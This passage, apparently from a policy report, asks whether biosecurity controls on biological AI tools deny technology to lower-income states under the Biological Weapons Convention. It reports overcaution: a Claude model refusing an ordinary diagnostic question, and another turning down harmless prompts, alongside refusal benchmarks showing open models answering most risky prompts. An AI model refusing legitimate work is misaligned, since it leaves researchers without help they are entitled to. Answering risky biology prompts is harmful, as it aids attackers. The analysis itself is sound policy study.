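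A biologist without a local data centre can rent processors in another country. But low-income countries' share of US cloud computing exports in 2023 rounds to zero. The World Bank puts the price of an Amazon virtual machine powered by Nvidia's H100 at $98 an hour, though many protein models can run on something much cheaper. Renting also requires a good internet connection. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones, though scientists are presumably better connected than the general population.

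Subscriptions to general-purpose models are a smaller expense, but their dollar price is usually the same everywhere. In June 2026, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, and free users could send 10 messages every five hours before OpenAI moved them to a weaker model, according to Michigan Public (2026). AI Governance for All's *Artificial Intelligence for the few* uses a UN-derived test that counts a digital service as affordable if it costs no more than 2 per cent of national income per head. At $240 a year, ChatGPT Plus passes only where income per head is at least $12,000, a little below the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country. In Malawi, where income per head is roughly $600, a year's subscription would cost about 40 per cent of that. The test overstates the expense for many researchers, since an employer or a free academic grant may pay for it.

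Laboratory supplies are a bigger problem. A survey of 130 life scientists in 20 African countries found reagents and equipment priced 25 to 116 per cent above British list prices, according to *Strengthening Biomedical Research and Healthcare in Africa Through Localized Reagent Production*. The price comparison covered only ten common items from one major distributor, according to *How slow, costly lab supplies are hurting research in Africa*, an article in the Tanzanian outlet Mwanaspoti. The article also reports that researchers waited three to six months for supplies and that 38 per cent had no procurement team.

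These shortages are especially damaging for protein research. *Translational barriers to phage endolysin deployment for antimicrobial resistance control in Africa* concerns endolysins, proteins that kill bacteria and might replace failing antibiotics. Making, purifying and testing such a protein requires a steady supply of imported materials, however good the computer design is.

Ordinary purchasing can take longer than getting an export licence. A first American licence to share biological information can take a month or more. When the SeqAfrica project began buying two DNA sequencers for laboratories in Nigeria and Tanzania in 2020, negotiating terms with the supplier took 8 months for one and 11 months for the other. Delivery and installation took another 9 to 10 months, according to *SeqAfrica*.

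Africa's laboratories have improved considerably since then. By 2024, 53 of the African Union's 55 member states could sequence genomes, according to ASLM and PFSCM's *Strengthening Africa's genomic surveillance* (2026), which identifies supply chains as the next problem. Even in South Africa, one of the continent's best-equipped countries, sequencing kits for a recent tuberculosis study often took more than six weeks to arrive (*Evaluation of the GenoScreen Deeplex Myc-TB workflow for drug-resistant tuberculosis testing*).

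Researchers often cite infrastructure as the main barrier to using AI. It was the most common barrier in *Landscape and training opportunities in artificial intelligence for biosciences in Latin America*, a survey of 118 bioscientists that counted computing power, cloud services and internet connections as infrastructure. *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa by accelerating drug discovery through data science* adds that many African laboratories have nobody on site with the computing skills to set up AI tools.

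For most researchers in lower-income states, then, permission is probably not the main obstacle today. But few biological AI tools have had strict controls so far, so researchers have had little chance to encounter this obstacle and report it. A shortage of money can also lead to a refusal, because a group without a grant may fail NTI's level 4 funding test. That group will also struggle to pay for an alternative.

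Permission may matter most to laboratories that lack nothing else. A well-equipped group in São Paulo or Karachi might already have processors, reagents and trained staff. Controls could therefore prevent more research in middle-income states than in the poorest ones, even if applicants from the poorest states get more refusals. Access rules are also much cheaper to fix than a shortage of laboratories, so they may be worth fixing even where they are a minor obstacle.

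### Can open models fill the gap?

A researcher whom one company refuses can often ask an open-weight model instead. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick compared the two options using a question about clinical metagenomics, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is infecting them. Human DNA can swamp the microbes' DNA, so laboratories burst the human cells with saponin, a soap-like plant compound, and destroy the DNA that spills out. Constantinides and Quick asked the models how saponin bursts the cells and why it works best in very salty conditions.

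Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models from Chinese companies. Quick, an expert on the subject who wrote the question, gave Opus 5's answer 75 per cent. The two best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85 per cent. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

This comparison used one question and one grader, so it can't show which models are better at biology. The two best answers also came from models running at maximum effort, while Opus 5 ran one setting lower. At that setting, no open model beat Opus 5, and DeepSeek scored only 60 per cent. The comparison does show that a frontier model can refuse an ordinary question about diagnosing patients, and that free-to-download models can answer it well. Quick works at a British university, so this kind of refusal also happens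 in rich countries.

Many people in lower-income states already use Chinese models, mostly for reasons other than the controls. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that use of DeepSeek is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. It puts DeepSeek's market share at 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, where US services face restrictions. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's growth to its free chatbot, its open licence and promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Microsoft sells competing products and bases its estimates partly on data from its own software, but price and availability are plausible explanations.

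Chesterman and Loy (2026) warn in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers in the Global South often depend on free versions of commercial models, which companies can limit or withdraw at any time. Open weights reduce this risk, because another company can host the same model if the first one stops. But the largest open models need more computing power than most poor laboratories have, so researchers there would still rely on someone else's servers.

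Open general-purpose models are also poor substitutes for restricted biological AI tools because the two do different jobs. Few lower-income states besides China build many such tools.

The Ersilia Model Hub, an open-source collection of AI models for drug discovery, is the closest thing to an alternative designed for researchers in these states. *Bridging the AI Divide in Drug Discovery* describes how African scientists learned to use it through a simple graphical interface. The hub helps chemists decide which compounds to test against malaria, for example, but it would not replace a restricted model of viral evolution. *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa* suggests it may be unrealistic to expect the continent to generate all the data for such models alone. The article recommends making models trained on worldwide data available in African laboratories or through free or affordable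 websites.

### Do the substitutes have fewer safeguards?

Open-weight models generally refuse far fewer dangerous requests than the most cautious closed models. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) used SecureBio's benchmark to test 52 models on 398 prompts they thought models should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless prompts. The table shows some results.

| Model | Weights | Risky prompts refused |
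|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-oss 120B (OpenAI) | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM 5.2 (China) | Open | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (China) | Open | 5.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model gave the information requested, but did not check whether it was correct or usable, so the figures do not measure how much the answers would help an attacker. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. Most of its mistaken refusals were on questions close to dangerous subjects.

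An open model will not always be more helpful. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 per cent of the harmless protein-design requests from Weidener and colleagues, but under 30 per cent of the risky prompts in BioTIER. The two sets of prompts were very different, and the hosting services the researchers used may have added their own filters. Someone running a private copy would avoid any such filters, but not any refusals trained into the model.

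Substitution therefore eases the burden but also moves some users to models with fewer safeguards. An honest tuberculosis researcher is no more dangerous after switching, and an attacker could use the same open models either way. The main loss is oversight. Anthropic discovered the chikungunya project described in its September report because the applicants were using Claude. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company could have noticed.

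Refusing borderline questions is also harder to justify because people can use other models. Marshall and colleagues note that open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, so a refusal can keep some capability out of reach for a while. But it achieves little when a free model can answer just as well, as several did with the question about saponin.

Companies could give researchers less reason to switch by making their filters more precise. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5 per cent of the risky prompts, up from 45.5 per cent in the first test, but the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

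## Is it fair to call these controls technology denial?

The charge of technology denial is strongest when a government refuses a licence to a peaceful buyer, and weakest when a developer asks for proof of identity that an honest applicant can supply. Governments have rarely made this charge about AI so far. At BWC meetings in 2025 and 2026, they argued about sanctions and export licences, much as they had for decades. No government seems to have complained formally that a developer refused it access to an AI model.

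### What governments have said

Most of the recent statements repeat the older complaint about equipment, materials and know-how. Sharma (2025), in *BWC at 50*, summarises what developing countries told the treaty's working group in August 2025. The Non-Aligned Movement argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weaknesses in how states carry out Article X, and Laos called access to scientific resources a "legal right". India asked for cooperation but also stressed each state's own duties, such as managing research on dual-use agents. In October, South Africa (2025) told a UN General Assembly committee that Article X should promote the right to exchange technology for peaceful purposes, in a statement that does not mention AI.

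Iran was blunter in late 2025, calling restrictions on peaceful cooperation "clearly incompatible" with Article X and demanding that the states responsible remove them without delay. It singled out economic sanctions, which diplomats call unilateral coercive measures. According to NTI, states were still arguing in August 2026, with some pressing for easier access and others defending their sovereign right to restrict transfers.

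African governments have taken a more balanced position. In their *Declaration by the representatives of African States Parties*, adopted in Nairobi in November 2025, the African states parties to the BWC (2025) asked every member to have effective export controls. They also insisted that nobody use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, and claimed a right to "equitable access" to biological technologies. That wording could cover AI models, but the declaration never mentions AI. According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament chief did mention AI when opening the same conference, warning that it lowers the barriers to acquiring biological weapons.

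When diplomats do mention AI, they usually treat it as a danger, an opportunity or a tool for inspectors. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC working group, opened its August 2026 session by citing reports of AI-designed viruses, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Speaking as chair and not for Brazil, he saw in them both new security challenges and opportunities for medicine. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States encouraged countries to join an AI verification initiative. That October, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs raised AI in connection with chemical weapons, offered to help developing countries build their skills, and described the peaceful use of science as the "legitimate right of all countries".

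The closest thing to a complaint about AI came from Pakistan, in a UN statement made by mid-2024. Pakistan warned that AI was adding to unprecedented biological and chemical risks, and asked governments to reduce them "without impeding access or raising new barriers for cooperation". It accepted that states would keep regulating sensitive technologies, provided the controls were proportionate and did not discriminate. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-Rosalind or its trusted-access programmes for biology, so Pakistan was warning about possible future barriers.

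The near-silence may have reasons other than consent. Many of the restrictions are only months old, and Meyer has remarked that diplomacy moves much more slowly than science, according to ANI's *Science evolves at the speed of light, diplomats move slowly* (2025). CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that some delegates also wanted the working group's text to be "technology-agnostic" so that it would not go out of date. The recommendations on science in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) refer to "emerging and converging technologies" and do not name AI. If states agree on a right of access in similarly general terms, they could later invoke it to seek access to an AI model.

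### Resolution 76/234 and the New Delhi summit

China's UN General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses is just as general and does not mention AI. *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), resolution 76/234, expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urges states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their obligations. One passage goes further than Article X, calling for control arrangements to ensure that developing countries face no restrictions at all on the peaceful technology they need for sustainable development. Taken literally, that could rule out even a modest identity check. But the resolution also says that countries should not misuse peaceful cooperation to spread weapons.

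The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China led the effort, but its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan and 13 African states. The Assembly passed a second version in 2022 and a third in 2024, each with more votes in favour than the last. The resolutions are not binding, and the growing vote shows support for a principle that governments could apply to AI in quite different ways.

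The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 dealt more directly with AI in science. Its declaration favours lowering barriers to the infrastructure researchers need, and takes note of a voluntary network of institutions that use AI in science. The declaration is non-binding and mostly about sharing resources. It does not settle who may use a biological model that its developer considers dangerous.

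### Does Article X cover AI models?

The case for calling these controls technology denial starts with Article X's promise to exchange "scientific and technological information". A model's weights fit that description reasonably well, because they record what the model learned from biological data. The US government would find it awkward to disagree, because its short-lived AI diffusion rule put certain weights on the list of controlled technology.

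But the promise covers information "for the use of bacteriological (biological) agents and toxins for peaceful purposes". A model that predicts how Lassa virus evades immunity clearly concerns a biological agent. A model that designs drugs to bind to human proteins might not. On a strict reading, Article X therefore gives developing countries a stronger claim to the tools that security specialists most want to restrict than to many harmless ones. A broader reading would rely on the rest of the article, which requires parties to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development.

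Article X also doesn't require exchange to take the form of a download. A government could argue that hosted access is the "fullest possible" exchange for a risky model, since users get the answers while the developer can still watch for misuse. That seems reasonable if the service is affordable and open to legitimate users everywhere, but not if the host doesn't serve some countries.

Defenders of the controls reply that Article III obliges states to withhold technology, and in some cases it does. A government that knowingly gave a weapons programme a model for designing pathogens would presumably breach it. But Article III does not require a government to refuse a vaccine institute access because the institute is new or in a poor country.

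Fairness is harder to judge when a supplier can't tell whether a buyer's purpose is peaceful. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't say how sure a government must be before it refuses. An applicant's sincerity isn't enough, since some scientists in the Soviet weapons program believed their research was peaceful. A low threshold for refusal makes sense for a tool that might help make bird flu spread between people, but much less sense for one that predicts the structure of a cassava protein. Since each state interprets Article X for itself, a supplier and a buyer can each claim to be following the treaty.

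### Who sets the criteria?

A few states and companies set most of the criteria. The Australia Group agrees on its control lists in private, companies write their own terms, and NTI drew up its framework with participants from American and European organisations. All three fall well short of the standard in Resolution 76/234, which calls for control arrangements that are "transparent and open to participation by all States".

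Defenders of the controls usually argue that somebody had to act. BWC members have agreed no common criteria for transfers since the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, and a company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for 189 governments. This is a good reason to start without everyone's agreement, but it doesn't explain why outsiders should have so little say in later revisions. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and Pakistan proposed a mechanism for export controls and cooperation under the BWC in 2016, so at least some critics have offered an alternative to having no controls.

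The complaint that refusals come without reasons or appeal fits the AI companies, but not American export licensing, where the exporter can appeal. Companies have some reason to withhold details, since a full explanation could teach an impostor how to pass next time. But a developer could tell Dr Banda, without giving much away, that it was unable to confirm that her institute exists, and she could then send a letter from the health ministry.

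### Does a state answer for a company's refusal?

Article X binds states, so a researcher has no claim under it against OpenAI or Anthropic. The researcher's government might have a claim against the United States, depending on whether the decision to deny access counts as the US government's. The standard test comes from rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is exercising governmental authority granted by law, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

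| Refusal | Whose decision is it? | Does Article X apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A government refuses a licence for DNA-synthesiser software | The government's | Yes, though states disagree about what justifies a refusal |
| A company refuses because sanctions or export law require it | The government's, to the extent of the law | Yes, to the legal requirement |
| A company refuses after informal government pressure | The company's, unless the government directed it | Perhaps, but the pressure would be hard to prove |
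| A company leaves a country off its list by choice | The company's | Not to the company, and only weakly to its government |
| A government laboratory refuses access to a model it hosts | Probably the government's | Yes |

By this test, the US government isn't responsible for Anthropic's 2025 decision not to serve Ethiopia, which OpenAI was serving at the time. The government would be more responsible where its sanctions forbid a service, because the company then has no choice.

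Article IV of the treaty requires governments to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from making biological weapons, but no article requires them to make companies sell to peaceful customers. A critic could still argue that a government that has promised to "facilitate" exchange should act when its companies shut out whole countries, for example by publishing guidance on whom they may safely serve. That is a sensible policy, but only a generous reading of Article X would make it a legal duty.

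Governments could become more directly responsible if they took over the hosting, as Rivera proposes for US national laboratories. That might make access cheaper for poorer institutes, but it would also make a private refusal much more like an official one, and the Malawian government would have a stronger case for raising it in Geneva.

### Do refusals depend on risk or nationality?

Defenders are right that many controls, including NTI's framework and the companies' content filters, don't depend on nationality. These controls may still burden Dr Banda more than Dr Visser, but "unequal" describes that better than "denial", particularly if Dr Banda can get access by sending different evidence.

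Export controls often depend on the destination, as the American rule on DNA-synthesiser software does. Officials can defend treating the Netherlands and Malawi differently as a judgement about risk, since they know the Dutch authorities have strong re-export controls. But Malawi's absence from the Australia Group is very weak evidence about the risk from any particular laboratory there.

Country blocks are the hardest controls to defend as judgements about a user's risk, because they apply regardless of who the user is. It's fair to call them denial in ordinary speech, even when Article X doesn't apply to the company responsible. Anthropic has found worrying research in blocked regions, which supports caution about some users there but doesn't show that an Ethiopian cholera researcher is more dangerous than a Kenyan one.

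Defenders also point out that most biological AI tools remain open, and few have any documented safeguard. This is a strong reply to the claim that poor countries are being cut off from biological AI in general, but it doesn't help a virologist who needs a restricted tool and can't find a substitute. The openness also depends mostly on developers' choices, which can change from one version to the next, as happened with AlphaFold.

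"Denial" also suggests a deliberate policy of keeping technology away from someone. That fairly describes some American policy towards China, a rival that US officials openly want to hold back, and Senator Cotton defends his DNA-sequence bill partly in those terms. For Malawi or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the restrictions look more like a side effect of rules that someone else designed with other countries in mind. A side effect can still be unfair, but officials could fix it with a narrower rule without changing their policy towards China.

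### What do specialists from lower-income states want?

Some specialists from these countries want more safeguards, though their governments' statements on Article X give little sign of this. Geoffrey Otim, a Ugandan biosecurity specialist, has asked BWC members to consider a common safety framework for AI that designs biology, according to *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The framework would harmonise safety filters, risk-based access tiers, and definitions of what is off limits. Otim also wants it to ensure that the Global South can use safeguarded versions of beneficial tools. He accepts tiered access but objects, in effect, to letting a few developers set the tiers.

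Rimsha Malik, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, is more critical of openness. In *Governing the Unseen*, published in Modern Diplomacy, Malik observes that the world celebrated the free release of protein-structure tools without any UN body first assessing whether they made biological threats worse. Malik favours rules that leave routine biomedical AI alone and focus on high-impact tools, and argues that most states, especially in the Global South, would find a plan for shared protection against disease more convincing than abstract talk of technological restraint.

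Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025), in *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, call for stronger safeguards across Southeast Asia, with the regional bloc ASEAN setting common principles on transparency and helping its members build expertise. They work in Singapore, one of the region's few high-income countries. Some of their fears go well beyond the evidence. They suggest that AlphaFold could let attackers design weapons against people with specific genetic traits, but predicting a protein's shape is very far from designing such a weapon. If ASEAN governments restricted AlphaFold for that reason, they would deny their own researchers a useful tool for little gain in security.

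Regional rules would have very little to build on. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South*, written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, found that 27 per cent of the 141 countries it examined had a national AI strategy, and that none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. NTI urged these governments to push for robust regulation in the rich countries where companies build most of the models, as long as it doesn't hold back better healthcare. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint about technology denial, since it asks for more control in the supplier countries.

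Chinese specialists have joined similar appeals. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which China's main arms control association signed, backs coordinated measures that guard against misuse and preserve biology's benefits. An expert dialogue whose working group met in Shanghai and elsewhere sought ways to reduce the risks of AI in biology "without unduly limiting" its development, according to INHR/CNAS (2025).

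These views come from a few people, most of whom work on security. A virologist whose questions a model keeps refusing might feel differently, and participants in CEPI's Nairobi workshop cared a lot about who would make the decisions. Still, none of the specialists quoted here asks developers to release every model. They mostly want controls focused on the dangerous tools and help using the rest.

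Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told the same UNIDIR panel that BWC members should count cloud computing and credits for secure API access as "equipment" under Article X. A rich country could then meet part of its obligation by paying for Dr Banda's institute to use a hosted model, and the developer wouldn't have to publish sensitive weights. This would be cheap compared with building a laboratory. But a donor can stop paying and a host can close an account, so a government that already suspects technology denial may prefer a model its scientists can download and keep.

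## Could perceived denial keep states out of common rules?

A government that suspects technology denial might refuse to join common AI biosecurity rules, or might host tools that other countries restrict. The worry is reasonable, because a sense of unfairness led Indonesia to stop sharing bird flu samples in 2007. But no government is widely known to have rejected an AI biosecurity rule for this reason, and few such rules exist yet.

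### How the argument works

Because models and biological data cross borders easily, the argument goes, safety rules work only if nearly every country follows them. No one can force countries to join, and those that suspect technology denial will stay out. Anyone who wants a restricted tool will then look for it in those countries.

How many countries must cooperate with a rule depends on what it controls. One uncooperative government could defeat a ban on hosting a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can supply the whole world from a single server. A rule about how developers build and test models needs far fewer countries, since the United States and China account for most biological AI models. Rules on pathogen data need the cooperation of the countries where the pathogens circulate, so Nigeria would matter a great deal to any rule on Lassa virus data, even though it builds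 very few models.

Common rules can still be useful if some states stay out. Zakaria and colleagues treat DNA screening as one of several imperfect layers of defence, so each supplier that starts screening makes it a little more likely that someone will notice a suspicious order. They also warn that the overall risk still depends on the least careful suppliers. A half-complete system might catch a clumsy attacker, but a patient one would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

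States also have less freedom to stay out of common rules than the argument implies. The UN Security Council can oblige every state to act, as it did on export controls in 2004, although any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Large buyers can impose rules too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign supplier that wants those customers has to meet American screening requirements, whether or not its own government supports them.

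Mehta and Hopkins suggest that US rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global DNA orders. The overall danger may fall by less than half, because a malicious buyer can choose a supplier the rules don't cover. But market pressure can lead companies to screen orders even where their governments have not acted. China has no national policy on DNA screening, yet two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders.

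### Which rules are at stake, and who has joined?

Most of the existing rules are voluntary and apply to scientists or companies. Only some of them mention AI.

| Rule | Who can join | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on AI protein design (2024) | Individual scientists | 186 signatories at the April 2025 count, eight of them in lower-income states |
| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines (2021) | Scientists and institutions | A global network of science academies supports them, but BWC members disagree about whether to acknowledge them |
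| DNA synthesis screening | Suppliers, or governments through their laws | 69 of more than 700 known suppliers visibly screen |
| Draft report of the BWC Working Group | All BWC members, by consensus | Mostly agreed, but not adopted |

*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) is the only one of these written specifically for biological AI. It grew out of a summit at the University of Washington in October 2023, and more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed it by its launch in March 2024, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. Signatories promise to look for risks in their software before releasing it and to limit the release of any tool with serious risks they can't resolve. They also agree to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

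Of the 186 signatories in April 2025, 105 listed an American affiliation. Another 51 were in Europe, 7 in Canada and 15 in other high-income countries such as Australia, Japan and South Korea. The remaining eight were in lower-income states, six in China and two in Mexico. No signatory was from an institution in Africa or South Asia, although a separate list of supporters includes staff of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and the African Society for Laboratory Medicine.

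Most signatories were American or European, but this seems to reflect where protein-design laboratories are more than a boycott. The commitments also favor open science, since they start from openness and warn against exaggerating risks to justify restrictions. Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Dual-use dilemma*, a commentary for an Indian weekly, noted where the signatories came from but objected that scientists' pledges ignore the political and economic forces that drive research, which is a different complaint from technology denial.

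The Tianjin guidelines are ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct, on subjects such as training and the oversight of research. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed them with the InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies. In October 2025 the draft report of the BWC Working Group welcomed them as "one of the useful models for voluntary use".

The main resistance has since come from the United States, which helped to champion the guidelines in 2022. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that by December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others, and attributes this to political change in Washington. In August 2026 the American delegation proposed deleting the reference to the guidelines. China had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of the stronger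 "endorse", and said it would go no further. The United States is the largest supplier of biological AI, so technology denial can't explain its objection to a voluntary code.

DNA screening has the most holdouts, but few of them seem to be refusing in protest. Zakaria and colleagues conclude that suppliers and countries often fail to adopt it because they have no policy on the subject, can't easily afford it or don't know what the rules require. Researchers interviewed across 15 African countries reported encountering little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear regulations. Even the countries furthest ahead have gaps. The UK's guidance is voluntary, the EU doesn't expect to adopt its proposed law until 2027, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

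Signing up also doesn't guarantee good screening. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry consortium.

Similar caution applies to the annual reports that BWC members are supposed to file on their biological research and laws. In 2025, 111 members filed one. Sharma found that most of those that didn't were developing countries, and gives their lack of resources as one reason. A government with two officials covering every weapons treaty may miss a deadline without intending it as a protest.

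### Where the BWC Working Group stands

BWC members set up the Working Group in 2022 to find ways to strengthen the treaty. The group has no power to regulate AI models, and proposals that directly address AI are still at an early stage. They include Geoffrey Otim's idea of a common safety framework and an American plan, which President Trump announced in September 2025, to use AI to help verify compliance with the treaty.

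The part of the October 2025 draft closest to AI governance is a scientific advisory mechanism. Every member could nominate an expert to a review group, and a committee of up to 25 specialists would then report on new technologies that might help or threaten the treaty. AI could easily be one of the committee's first subjects. The mechanism could only give advice, but members currently have no shared body to tell them which biological AI tools are dangerous.

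The draft pairs this scientific mechanism with one for cooperation under Article X, the clause on peaceful exchange. A 20-country steering group would choose projects, such as laboratory training, for a voluntary fund to support. During the August 2026 session, delegates rearranged parts of the text so that the decisions on the two mechanisms mirrored each other, which CBW Events took as a sign of how closely governments connect them. Delegates adopt their report by consensus, and each part is provisional until they agree on the whole, so a state dissatisfied with the cooperation mechanism could hold up the scientific one. This is the most likely way for a dispute over technology denial to affect AI governance.

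The group has moved slowly towards agreement:

| Session | Result |
|---|---|
| 8–12 December 2025 | No final report, with about half the draft agreed |
| 9–13 February 2026 | Modest progress, and another session without a final report |
| 17–21 August 2026 | 93.5 per cent of the text agreed, formally or informally |
| 7–11 December 2026 | Last planned session, with no outcome yet as it opened |

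UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the December 2026 session with a video message urging members to strengthen the treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The tenth review conference is due in 2027, and members are to set its dates at their annual meeting on 14–16 December 2026.

The remaining disagreements include long-standing ones over sanctions and refused exports. In August the chair referred the issue of sanctions to a small group led by India and Norway, and CBW Events judged it probably the hardest issue. On the last day, delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions after rewriting it to recall the decisions of earlier review conferences, but they left one sub-paragraph open.

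Iran is the best current example of a state whose grievance over denial makes agreement harder. It objects strongly to sanctions, and in December 2025 it repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). But Iran also has other concerns. The only working paper submitted before the August session was Iran's, on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

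Russia has been the other main objector. It wants members to consider reporting on their military laboratories abroad, and its objections to the role of observers have prevented substantive annual meetings since 2022. The United States has questioned references to legally binding verification and opposed letting donors other than member states pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands replied that it probably wouldn't contribute if the EU couldn't. So a rich country is also obstructing the part of the package that developing countries most want. Several obstacles to consensus would remain even if every dispute over export licences were settled.

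If the talks fail, the states that complain of denial could lose the most. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates are already wondering about moving the work to another forum, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so countries that held out for better access to technology could end up with rules under a treaty that doesn't promise them any.

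### The protocol talks of 1995–2001

The earlier attempt to strengthen the BWC is the obvious precedent. Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in the Ad Hoc Group tried to write a legally binding protocol, with declarations and inspections to check whether members were complying.

Export controls were one of the most divisive subjects. According to *BWC Article X*, most states accepted that controls helped prevent the spread of biological weapons, but some thought the Australia Group applied them unfairly to developing countries. A few wanted to abolish all restrictions on trade between members, arguing that a country that had passed inspections should no longer need a licence to buy equipment such as a fermenter. Others wanted the protocol to include a procedure for ruling on refused sales. Supplier countries replied that Article III left decisions on sales to each government.

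The Non-Aligned Movement also wanted a committee to oversee cooperation under Article X. Negotiators made progress on the activities the committee might support, including training and disease surveillance, but disagreed over whether it could judge how well a country was meeting its obligations or prescribe new ones.

These quarrels probably slowed the talks, but the United States ended them by rejecting the draft. In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the draft would not give enough confidence that countries were complying and would put American security and business secrets at risk. That December the United States tried to end the group's mandate. Some delegations wanted to continue without American support, but the consensus rule made that impossible.

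The export-control dispute may have contributed to the protocol's failure. American officials feared that the protocol would be used to weaken the Australia Group, although their main objections concerned verification and secrecy. The dispute may also have hurt the protocol by delaying it, because an earlier draft would have gone to the Clinton administration instead of the more hostile Bush administration. But Clinton's officials had their own doubts about inspections, so a faster negotiation might have failed too. No one can know whether the critics of export controls would have accepted the final text, since the United States rejected it first.

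The talks are therefore weak evidence that perceived denial keeps states out of common rules. Most of the governments that complained about denial wanted a stronger treaty with more obligations, and the state that walked away was a supplier. Sharma finds a similar pattern today, in which developing countries generally favour legally binding verification and richer ones are more reserved about it.

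### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples

Indonesia's dispute with the World Health Organization (WHO) is a much better example of unfairness changing a state's behavior. By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Like other governments, Indonesia sent free virus samples to a WHO laboratory network, which used them to track the disease and supplied suitable strains to vaccine companies. Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company had made an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking them. In a pandemic, rich countries would probably buy most of the doses.

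Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, stopped sending virus samples and demanded a fairer system. Indonesia shared a few more later in 2007 but withheld most for several years. This deprived other countries of information about a virus that might have caused a pandemic. It was also risky for Indonesia, because outside laboratories could have helped it detect dangerous changes in the virus.

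Supari had motives besides the price of vaccines. In a 2008 book she suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons, and standing up to foreign powers was popular at home. But unfair access was her central complaint, and other developing countries took it seriously enough to negotiate over it for four years.

In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which linked the sharing of viruses to the sharing of benefits.

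| Who | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Governments | Promptly share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic |
| Laboratories in the WHO network | Use a standard contract, and not seek patents on the shared materials |
| Vaccine and antiviral manufacturers that receive the materials | Accept at least two commitments from a list of six |
| Companies that use the network | Together pay half of its annual running costs |

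A vaccine company could donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it was produced, and reserve another 10 per cent for WHO to buy at an affordable price. It could instead license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO may negotiate the percentages between 5 and 20. Indonesia won a system in which companies owed something in return for samples, but it did not win full control of its viruses, because governments that share samples under the framework have no right to approve each new use of them.

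The settlement covers only influenza, and mainly physical samples rather than genetic sequences. In September 2026, governments were still negotiating a similar bargain for other pathogens, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

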